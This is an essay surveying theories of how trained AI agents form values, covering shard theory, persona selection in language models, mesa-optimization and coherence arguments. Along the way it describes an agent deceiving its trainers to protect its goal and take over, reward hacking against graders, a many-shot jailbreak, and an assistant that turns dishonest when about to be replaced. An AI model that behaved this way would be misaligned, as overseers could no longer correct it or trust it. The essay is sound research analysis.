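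Eventually the agent understands its own training. If diamonds are still its main motive, it tries to protect that motive from further updates, for the same reason Turner's trash-collecting robot would avoid the reward button. In the story it succeeds, takes over the world and fills it with diamonds. For this to work, the agent has to care about diamonds before it becomes clever enough to deceive its trainers.

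That part of the account is less plausible now, because trainers can't assume that a pretrained language model knows too little to behave differently in training.

Turner is also unsure whether the value would survive changes in how the agent understands itself. For example, a robot that learned to approach diamonds might discover that it actually runs on servers at several sites, and it isn't obvious what being near a diamond would then mean to it. He also accepts that AI systems will have different learning biases from people, and thinks that only experiments can show whether the theory applies to them.

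### Reward as a chisel

If Turner's story is roughly right, designers should choose rewards based on the values those rewards build. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) compares a training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful at that stage because of the behaviour it leads to, even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as it can.

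Many alignment researchers divide the alignment problem in a way that conflicts with this view. Outer alignment is the task of finding a reward function, or a loss function (a score that training is designed to lower), that would make a model do what people want if the model optimised it. Inner alignment is the task of making the trained model optimise that function. Turner thinks neither task is necessary, and that each may be harder than the original problem.

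Turner's objection to the outer task is that an objective is safe to maximise only if it correctly scores every plan a very capable agent could think of. An agent that cares only about its score will look for plans that the objective overrates. If its score is the number of diamonds a clever judge expects from a plan, it has a motive to find a plan that fools the judge. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such objective will have errors of this kind. He adds that researchers haven't found a robust objective even for the modest task of copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else. He would rather train an agent to care about diamonds than train it to care about evaluations of diamonds and then defend the evaluator against it.

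Turner argues against the inner task by using people as an example. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his reward circuits, or to bring about the tastes and other events that normally activate them. Turner infers that past rewards nevertheless helped build the soldier's loyalty. If we split alignment into outer and inner, that loyalty counts as a failure of inner alignment, and so do love of family and concern for animals. If this is correct, insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

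People who do pursue the reward signal itself make inner alignment look undesirable. Turner cites a report of a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it and neglected her family. But the human case shows only that good values can develop without a safe objective. It gives little idea how often they would develop in networks with different reward schedules, and even people with similar reward circuits range from very kind to very cruel.

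Turner also rejects the idea that a safe agent must care about exactly one thing. He quotes Paul Christiano, whose description of this strategy includes a system that optimises only for the chosen objective. Turner expects trained agents to have many values by default and doesn't think all of them need to match ours. A shopper who likes both apples and bananas can buy them on one trip and pay for fuel once. Similarly, an AI that cared strongly about both people and paperclips might protect people and make paperclips.

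Udell is more optimistic still. He thinks that even if only some of an AI's shards reflected human values, they would bargain on our behalf, and that a small share of a vast future could still be worth a great deal. Turner warns that a weak concern for people might achieve nothing, because an agent might decide to remove it, just as a person who finds spiders interesting might go to therapy to lose their aversion to them. As the robot with two shards shows, the strength of a value can also depend on context, so a concern for people that is strong in the office might be weak in the kitchen.

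The split between outer and inner alignment is still useful. Treating the objective as the agent's goal gives a quick, rough prediction of what the agent will do, whereas tracing every update through a large network is far harder. Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the quick method to Newtonian mechanics and the more faithful chisel view to quantum mechanics. The split also lets some people work on better oversight while others work on how trained models generalise. Turner limits his criticism to plans that align an agent with a robust grader, and he doesn't reject everything called outer or inner alignment.

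### Mislabelled diamonds

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, found most of the diamond story plausible but thought it had a fatal flaw. The people who label the training examples make mistakes. Suppose they mistake some white sapphires for diamonds and reward the agent for approaching them. An influence towards whatever the trainers would call a diamond fits every reward, including the few that an influence towards real diamonds misses. Wentworth expects training to favour the influence that fits better, so the agent comes to value the labels. This is essentially Cotra's argument about graders' errors, with diamonds in place of honest answers.

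In the discussion below the diamond essay, Pope replied that it is very difficult for a learner to infer a distant process behind its rewards. People have to read neuroscience to discover their own reward circuits, because reflecting on their pleasures doesn't reveal them. Networks, too, often memorise exceptions to a simple rule. Wentworth partly agreed but pointed out that the agent doesn't need a theory of its labellers if their mistakes follow simple patterns. In one experiment with human feedback, an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper appeared to be grasping it.

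Pope then suggested that the agent would have many shards for slightly different versions of "diamond". For example, it might prefer polished stones to raw slabs because its labellers did. Wentworth doubted that a mixture would help. If shards could veto plans, one accurate shard might protect real diamonds, but he saw little reason to expect vetoes. If shards voted instead, he expected each one's weight to grow exponentially with the number of rewards it correctly predicted, so a handful of mistakes could decide the outcome.

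How much this matters depends on the rate of growth. If each mislabelled stone doubled the relative weight of the shard that follows the labels, ten of them would give it an advantage of about 1,000 to 1, but if each added 1 per cent, the advantage would be about 10 per cent. Turner objected that Wentworth was reasoning about systems that make predictions, and that policy-gradient updates aren't similar enough to those systems. Turner also asked for an example of a harmful shard that an agent could learn early in training. The question remained open because nobody in the exchange had measured the rate.

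Another commenter questioned whether early learning would matter as much as Turner needs it to. In very large networks each update makes only a small change, and training may strengthen every influence that fits the data instead of building on the one that formed first. A shard that follows the labels could then grow alongside the diamond shard, even if the trainers had planned the early training carefully.

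### The designer still has to choose

Wentworth also found faults in Turner's proposed reward. An agent rewarded for approaching diamonds may want to be near them and never consider making any. It might even dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the agent for increasing the number of diamonds in its environment. He found these faults using the rule of thumb that a trained agent will optimise whatever generates its reward, and noted that Turner had often criticised this rule.

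The same difficulty applies to any scheme that uses reward to shape an agent's values. Somebody still has to pick the rewards, and should ask where they are too generous and which behaviour would exploit that. Turner argues that an agent learns only from what it tries, so an exploit does no harm in training if the agent never finds it. The rewards have to be good in the situations that come up in training, but not for every plan the agent could imagine. He expects occasional mistakes to weaken the intended value gradually, without ruining it.

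On this view, designers have less to get right, but they need to know which values a given series of rewards will build, and nobody could predict this reliably in 2022. Turner identifies this as the central difficulty in alignment. Designers who treat reward as a goal can at least ask what would happen if an agent maximised it, whereas designers who think reward shapes an agent's values have to predict how rewards will change a network they mostly can't read.

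### A loose theory

Critics complained that nobody had defined "shard" precisely. There was no procedure for listing a trained network's shards, and no rule for deciding whether a liking for juice and a liking for lollipops are two shards or one. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always explain an agent's unexpected behavior by proposing that another shard was active.

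Defenders reply that a shard should be active in situations similar to those in which rewards formed it. In well-known experiments, people followed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. Defenders say this happened because people had been rewarded in the past for obeying those who look like authorities. If people became just as obedient around chihuahuas, that would be evidence against the theory, but almost any theory of learning would rule out that result too.

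Udell says shard theory would be wrong if training gave each agent a single goal that had happened to match reward, or if agents always pursued reward itself. He also names an observation that might refute it. As people grow older, they get better at recognising which of their past decisions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. An inborn circuit that responds to sugar shouldn't be able to track that kind of reflection, so it is unclear how the reflection could change their shards. Udell thought the research programme would probably fail, but he considered its competitors poorly supported too.

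Shard theory also doesn't fully explain how a baby's reflexes develop into an adult's plans. One reader of the diamond story observed that shards begin as if-then rules and end up negotiating like rational agents, with very little about what happens in between. Researchers had already struggled to explain how a bundle of simple habits could become a rational agent, and shard theory seemed to raise the same problem about the shards inside the agent. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap. He later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before taking the theory past its basics, and that he still hadn't experimentally confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

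Experimenters can test whether values depend on context by making the same comparison as with the robot's two jobs, even without a finished theory of shards. In a small network, they can also look for the parts that drive its choices, as Turner and others later did with a network trained to solve mazes.

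## The view that a language model's values belong to the characters it plays

Some researchers conclude that a language model's values belong to the characters it has learned to portray, and that post-training mainly determines which character users interact with. They reason that a language model has been trained on text about enormous numbers of people with goals before it receives its first reward, whereas the learner in shard theory starts with few concepts and no goals.

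### Why predicting text teaches characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model that had only been pretrained completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Continuing a quarrel on a web forum or a politician's speech requires the same kind of tracking.

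Pretraining doesn't favour one character's goals over another's. The network is scored on how well it predicts text that somebody else wrote, whether the character in that text is a poisoner or a nurse. Its predictions also have no effect on the text it sees next, so pretraining doesn't reward it for steering events towards text that is easy to predict.

To turn such a network into a chatbot, a developer can write a short description of a helpful assistant, add some sample dialogue and put the user's question at the end. The network then continues with what such a character would plausibly reply. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call this role play. The conversation keeps adding to the original description and may override it, so a user can lead the network to play a different character. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot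 threatened some users and told others it loved them, much like two stock characters in fiction, the rogue AI and the rejected lover.

Unlike most actors, a language model doesn't have to settle on a part before it starts. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot's answers fit a fox, a badger and an otter. When the player gives up, the chatbot says "fox", but if the player has it generate that reply again, it may say "otter", because it never chose an animal at the start. In the same way, a language model keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

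On this view, the network is a simulator, and the characters are simulacra that exist only while it runs. The idea was already circulating online in 2022. Shanahan and colleagues add that the simulator has no goals of its own, and that it is "role-play all the way down". But they mainly describe networks before reinforcement learning, and today's chatbots have had a lot of it.

### Post-training as a choice of character

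Marks and colleagues extend the idea to those chatbots. They use "the Assistant" for the character whose lines the network writes when it answers a user. After pretraining, the network has many hypotheses about this character, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about which hypothesis is right. If training reinforces answer $y$ to input $x$, then the weight of each possible character $c$ changes roughly like this:

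$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Characters who would probably have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose the network starts with 90 per cent of the weight on a conscientious programmer, 9 per cent on a careless one and 1 per cent on a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the three programmers leave a security hole 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. Training on one example with such a hole changes the weights to about 12, 23 and 65 per cent. The malicious programmer has other unpleasant traits, so the model's behaviour also changes in areas far removed from code. Models trained on insecure code have in fact expressed a wish to harm people.

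A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well, since most people who write insecure code are merely bad at security. If the careless programmer in the example left such holes half the time, he would get 88 per cent of the weight and the malicious one only 10. A defender replied that the holes in the training data looked deliberate. The commenter disagreed and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. That seems a fair demand, because the account's prediction depends on proportions that nobody in the exchange had measured.

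Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of German answers. Shard theory, which traces an agent's dispositions to past reinforcement, explains this less easily than the character view does.

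Anthropic's researchers also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued by saying its goal was to make paperclips, the standard goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. But the phrase already implied a secret goal, so the example shows where the paperclip goal came from and gives little reason to think the model had such a goal beforehand.

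### Whole characters and separate influences

Values depend on context in both shard theory and the persona view. In shard theory, a context activates particular influences, each with its own history of reinforcement. The cleaning robot cares more about its battery in the hallway, but this needn't change how it treats people. On the persona view, context is evidence about who is speaking. If the likely speaker changes, so do all the traits associated with that kind of speaker, including ones that haven't come up in the conversation.

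The two views can therefore predict different behaviour. Suppose post-training has rewarded a model for reporting errors in its own work and for not reading other people's private messages. A user chats with it for an hour in the style of a swaggering salesman, and it replies in the same style. Neither mentions errors or privacy. The user then asks the model to send a spreadsheet in which it has made a mistake.

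Suppose the conscientious Assistant would report the mistake 98 per cent of the time and a salesman would report it 40 per cent of the time. If the chat shifts the model from 95 per cent Assistant and 5 per cent salesman to an equal mix, reporting falls from about 95 per cent to 69 per cent. The model should also become more willing to read private messages, because the same change of character affects both habits.

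According to shard theory, the mistake activates the influence towards reporting it. The mistake is just as visible after the chat as before, so reporting should stay near its usual rate. A shard theorist could reply that the sales talk activated a competing shard for closing deals. But that shard would have no obvious bearing on private messages, so if both habits weakened together, the persona view would explain it better.

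The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training leaves a distribution of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further, so the Assistant need not be one coherent character in every context. For example, a user can sometimes get harmful help by first pasting in many dialogues in which an assistant agrees to everything, because they serve as strong evidence that this Assistant does too. A single character can also be inconsistent, like a man who is honest at work but lies to his wife. With enough narrowly specified characters, the persona view could match any behaviour that shards produce. It makes risky predictions only if the characters are limited to kinds common in the pretraining text.

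### Character traits inside the network

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. For flattery, they might average the activations over many flattering answers and subtract the average over plain ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{plain}}$$

They can then measure how far a new answer lies in the direction $v$. They can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes, to see whether it flatters more.

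Marks and colleagues report that in 2025 Chen and others found directions of this kind, called persona vectors, for traits including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector produced the matching behaviour. Instructions, examples in the conversation and further training all changed the model along the same directions, as one would expect if training and prompting both select among characters. The vector for evil could be split into parts for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and these parts also responded to pretraining text on those subjects.

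This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the network learned about people, but weaker evidence that traits come in bundles. If researchers could increase a model's flattery without changing anything else, flattery would look a lot like a shard.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) bears more directly on whole characters. It reports a single direction, linked to the default Assistant persona, that seems to encode properties of the Assistant and of the kinds of character it draws on. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters, and pushing a model the other way seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the models before post-training, where it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant. This suggests that post-training selected from a range of characters the model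 had already learned to represent in pretraining.

Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the Assistant's end of the axis, and so can some ordinary conversations, such as emotional ones. As the model moves away, it behaves less like the Assistant. This fits the prediction that context changes the character, but it doesn't show that honesty, kindness and respect for privacy all change together.

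Marks and colleagues also point out that this research may be biased, because features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those post-training creates, so researchers may find more of them. Some features appear only after post-training, including ones related to refusing requests. These made up under 1 per cent of the features in one study, but even a small share of features could have a large effect on what a model does.

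### The Assistant and the network behind it

If a network plays the same character in nearly every deployment, it may be pointless to distinguish the network's values from the character's. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between a chatbot acting for itself and only role-playing doing so starts to look moot once the chatbot can send email.

An experiment at Anthropic by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. Heads means that the model will calculate a probability with dice, a task the Assistant likes, and tails means that it will write a program to help poison a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the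 time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin each was assigned to. Before post-training, the model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

A neutral simulator should have no preference about how the coin lands. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other characters the network writes. Other results suggest that the Assistant doesn't appear in everything the model writes. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. The distinction between the network and its characters may also not last. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* argued that it breaks down partway through AI 2027, an imagined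 scenario of future AI development, once reinforcement learning has started to make the model quite different from a text predictor.

### Motives that belong to no character

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. For example, programs that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Large amounts of reinforcement learning might similarly give a language model goals that don't belong to any character it plays. In the most worrying version, an alien agent, often drawn as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth, uses the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own goals. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

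Marks and colleagues describe possibilities in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still conceal information it could give as Alice. Training for user engagement could also teach a network to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants attention.

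Marks and colleagues still expect post-training to rely mostly on characters, because adapting an ability the network already has is easier than building one from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. The argument is strongest when post-training consists of conversations that a human-like character could plausibly have. It is weaker for long training on tasks unlike anything in the pretraining text. Experiments on how much post-training adds have had mixed results. In one, models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, while in another, small models seemed to acquire new skill at chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues did not notice characters becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition.

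A character that fits ordinary behaviour may also be a poor guide to behaviour in rare situations. One assistant might always be honest, while another is honest unless it learns that developers are about to replace it. Ten thousand ordinary conversations fit both equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two. Fiction has many characters of the second kind. Marks and colleagues mention the hero of *Breaking Bad*, who becomes corrupt over the story. A network could portray an Assistant that is sincerely helpful and has no plan to change, but as part of a story in which it later goes bad.

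### The interpretationist reply

Some philosophers would reject the question of whether values belong to the network or the character. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written, then raises cases that are hard to explain this way. An interpretationist can explain such cases by granting that the models have beliefs and desires.

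Attributing desires to a network fresh from pretraining explains little, because the desires that explain its behavior in one conversation don't explain it in the next. But if the Assistant's values explain nearly everything a post-trained chatbot does, then they are the chatbot's own values, even though they began as a character's. By the same standard, a system that switches characters to hold people's attention itself wants to hold their attention.

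Even if the reply is right about whose values they are, we still need a way to choose between two sets of values that fit everything observed so far. An interpretationist can say that the answer depends on what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen, but we would still have to find out what it would do. Evidence from inside the network may help. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and on that approach findings like the Assistant axis count as evidence about which values to attribute.

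Attributing values to a system also works only to the extent that its choices are coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made the options in forced choices better or worse and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models they tested. A single set of values would not explain all of those choices, whether we attribute the values to the Assistant or to the network.

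## The view that capable agents end up with one coherent goal

Researchers have measured inconsistent choices in today's language models, but this may not last. Some expect any sufficiently capable agent to end up pursuing one coherent goal, whatever mixture of habits, shards or characters it started with. One reason is that training may favour a general procedure for searching through plans, and such a procedure needs something to search for. Another is that an agent with conflicting values wastes things it cares about, so it has a motive to reconcile them. Neither reason implies that the goal would be reward or what the designers intended.

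### A search procedure with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for better weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Many trained networks may be like the bottle cap, with training in the role of the designer. But a network could also learn to run its own searches, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

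A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the standard it uses to compare its options. This standard comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training arrives at it because it led to good scores on the training tasks, but in other situations it may rank options differently than the reward does. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors that were always red may have learned to search for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will skilfully plan a route to the furniture instead of a door.

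Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce search at all. An environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of selection, where each bit halves the range of policies still in the running. It can spend them on ready-made habits, which it must build separately for every situation, or on a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up. If the procedure costs $f(x)$ bits to build, each situation gets a total of

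$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and the procedure uses 50 bits for every bit it contributes. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 bits for each kind, while using everything for search provides 20. With 100 kinds, habits provide only 10 bits for each, and search still provides 20. With these numbers, search provides more than habits once there are more than 50 kinds of situation.

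Search also has a short description. A network could get through one maze by storing the list of turns, but that list gets longer as the maze does, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays the same length. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, so training might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues don't extend this argument from search to goals. It could be extended, because a single standard for comparing plans takes less room to store than many, but they instead assume in a footnote that search brings enough structure to produce coherent objectives. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

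A single goal might also shorten the description very little. The cleaning robot with two shards could use one search procedure in every room and still weight trash and charge differently in each, which would take only two extra numbers. If the training rewards differed between rooms, dropping those numbers would lower the robot's score. A preference for short descriptions therefore supports a shared search procedure much better than it supports a single goal.

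Other features of training work against search. A penalty on computing time favours habits over search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a partial search procedure may be useless, so training may never reach a complete one. But search is easier for a system that can store intermediate results, as language models can when they write out their reasoning before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that predicting people would encourage search, because a network that can work out how a person chooses between plans could reuse the same machinery to choose its own. On the persona view, the objective might then come from a character.

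### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one coin for each swap it wants. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and it accepts each time. It now has A again but only 7 coins, and each further cycle would cost it another 3. Philosophers call this a money pump. By its own standards, the agent would have done better to refuse every swap.

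A sensible agent would notice the cycle and stop after a round or two. Its choices would then depend on what it remembers. Once its memory counts as part of its situation, its preferences are no longer circular, so it has started to correct the inconsistency.

Values that depend on context can cause the same kind of loss. The robot in the earlier example scores job A at 7 and job B at 5 in the kitchen, and the other way round in the hallway. Suppose it also has some tokens, each worth 1 to it in either room. It starts in the kitchen with job B and pays a token to swap it for job A. In the hallway it pays another token to swap back. It returns to the kitchen with job B and two fewer tokens. If the robot foresaw this, it could save two tokens per trip by settling on either job for good.

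### What the theorems assume

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that such examples generalise. They cite "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the cited theorems and concluded that none of them proves this.

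The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent has a utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, but it doesn't show that violating them leads to losses. Savage's theorem has the same form and also derives the agent's probabilities from its choices. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C).

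That leaves money pumps, which have assumptions of their own. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offered one for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that three of them assume the remaining axiom, completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. If an agent can violate completeness without losing anything, the whole case may fail.

An agent violates completeness when it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If you had to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would. If the dollar makes no difference, you have a gap. Forcing people to choose can make a gap look like a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean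 Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data that developers use to train AI systems on human preferences for this reason, because the people supplying it generally can't answer that two options are incomparable.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. You hold the egg and a dollar, and he offers you the album for both. You have no preference either way, so you might accept. He then offers you just the egg for the album. You might accept again, which would leave you a dollar poorer.

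Your preferences permitted each of these swaps but didn't require them, whereas the agent with circular preferences wanted every swap. Thornley proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You gave up the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This policy never makes you take something you like less than an available alternative, as long as you know in advance which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and have transitive strict preferences.

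Critics replied that an agent with such a policy has in effect acquired a preference for the album over the bare egg. It does behave that way during this series of trades. But if someone offered it a new choice between the two, it could still take either, which an agent with a settled preference wouldn't do.

Gaps in an agent's preferences have odd consequences when chance is involved. Suppose the robot prefers one option to another only if it is better for both trash and charge. A safe job scores 1 on each. A gamble scores 4 on one and 0 on the other, and a coin toss decides which gets the 4. The gamble averages 2 on each, so the robot prefers it. Yet the robot doesn't prefer either of the gamble's possible results to the safe job. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps over a rich enough range of options must give up either the independence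 axiom or the principle that a gamble can be better than an alternative only if at least one of its possible results is better than one of the alternative's.

This is uncomfortable, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a complete set without contradiction.

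### A committee whose members hold vetoes

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that an agent with gaps could be seen as a committee in which every member has a veto. Each member has a utility function, but the committee as a whole does not. He and a colleague return to the idea, with themselves as the committee, in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings like this:

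| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David, acting as a committee, swap one pizza for another only if both gain. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If a single utility function represented each refusal as a tie, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, yet the committee prefers pepperoni.

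Nobody can run a money pump on the pair, because every swap they accept raises both their scores, so no series of swaps can bring them back to a pizza they have given up. If each shard could veto a plan, an agent made of shards might therefore keep its competing values without being exploitable.

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, convinced him that such a committee still misses out on gains. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each concession moves 10 percentage points of probability over the offers they expect. Mushroom becomes 10 points less likely, pepperoni becomes 10 points more likely, and anchovy stays as likely as before. David and John each gain 0.1 on average.

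If offers of pepperoni for anchovy were three times as common, David's concession would move 30 percentage points of probability. He would gain 0.2 from John's concession and lose 0.3 from his own, so he wouldn't sign. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a suitable lottery exists whenever one option is better than another and a third is comparable to neither. Once the committee has closed all such gaps in its preferences, one utility function represents its choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

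They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely. They also have to be far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. That combination makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

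In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) answered that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available one, and it never chooses something worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they will be able to trade it for anchovy, and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they rule out keeping the mushroom and take the anchovy. They may then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni, because they still have no preference between the two. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that it likes less than another available one, and extends the result to many choices under uncertainty.

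A critic objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. An agent that has picked one plan for every contingency then behaves just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone to the water. Petersen also proves limits on how many gaps in their preferences can close for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, and that none close if no new options turn up.

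Petersen has the stronger argument about what avoiding waste requires. The agent has to make its plans fit together, but it doesn't need a fixed exchange rate between its values before it picks a plan. Wentworth and Lorell could still be right about what training does in practice. If short-sighted vetoes reduce a network's reward, training would tend to remove them, and it may merge the values into one scale more easily than it produces Petersen's rule. Neither side offers evidence about that.

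### When the context is part of the outcome

Another defence of the robot that lost two tokens on every trip is that it may want job A in the kitchen and job B in the hallway, and it paid two tokens to get that. Someone who pays to put winter coats into storage in June and to get them out in December isn't the victim of a money pump. If the room counts as part of the outcome, one utility function describes everything the robot does, as it did for the hungry and thirsty rat.

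But the same defence works for any behaviour. The agent that went round in a circle might value "C just after giving up A", in which case it also got what it wanted. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap behaves as if it were maximising a score that is 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else. If coherence is this easy to achieve, we can't infer anything about how capable agents will behave from the prediction that they will be coherent.

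One remedy is to look at whether the agent restricts its own future choices. A robot that truly wants job B when it is in the hallway has no reason to prevent itself from choosing it there. The robot with two shards used a unit of charge to do that, which is a sign that its values conflict. Relabelling outcomes by room can't explain this behaviour.

### How broad values absorb narrow ones

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks an agent may change its values themselves, not only how it trades them off. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes an agent that comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions about honesty, fairness and harm, and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

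Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, or keeping the values one already has. In a neural network, conservatism could come from the small steps of gradient descent, and simplicity from the same bias in training that supports the argument for search. He compares the process to grokking, in which a network keeps training after it has fitted its training data and then becomes much better at handling new cases. A model might also reason its way to a broader value, and further training could then build that conclusion into its weights.

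Ngo expects AI systems to start with a mixture of values that people mostly approve of, and he worries about what these might merge into. A model that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power. Valuing obedience and appearing trustworthy might turn into a desire for high reward, although he doubts this would last, because reward has no clear meaning once training stops. Some mergers would be welcome, such as one that turned human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence.

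The reverse could also happen. A model that values resources of all kinds may end up valuing only money if it is trained further in settings where money is the only resource.

One commenter asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would choose to care about W instead. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve their economy for their sake without coming to love the economy itself. Ngo replied that narrow values often give no answer when they conflict, and that a broader value would settle such cases. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley and wrong to push someone in front of it, but also believe that using a lever makes no moral difference. The commenter answered that people act in these cases anyway, as if they were adding up two utility functions and choosing the option with the larger total.

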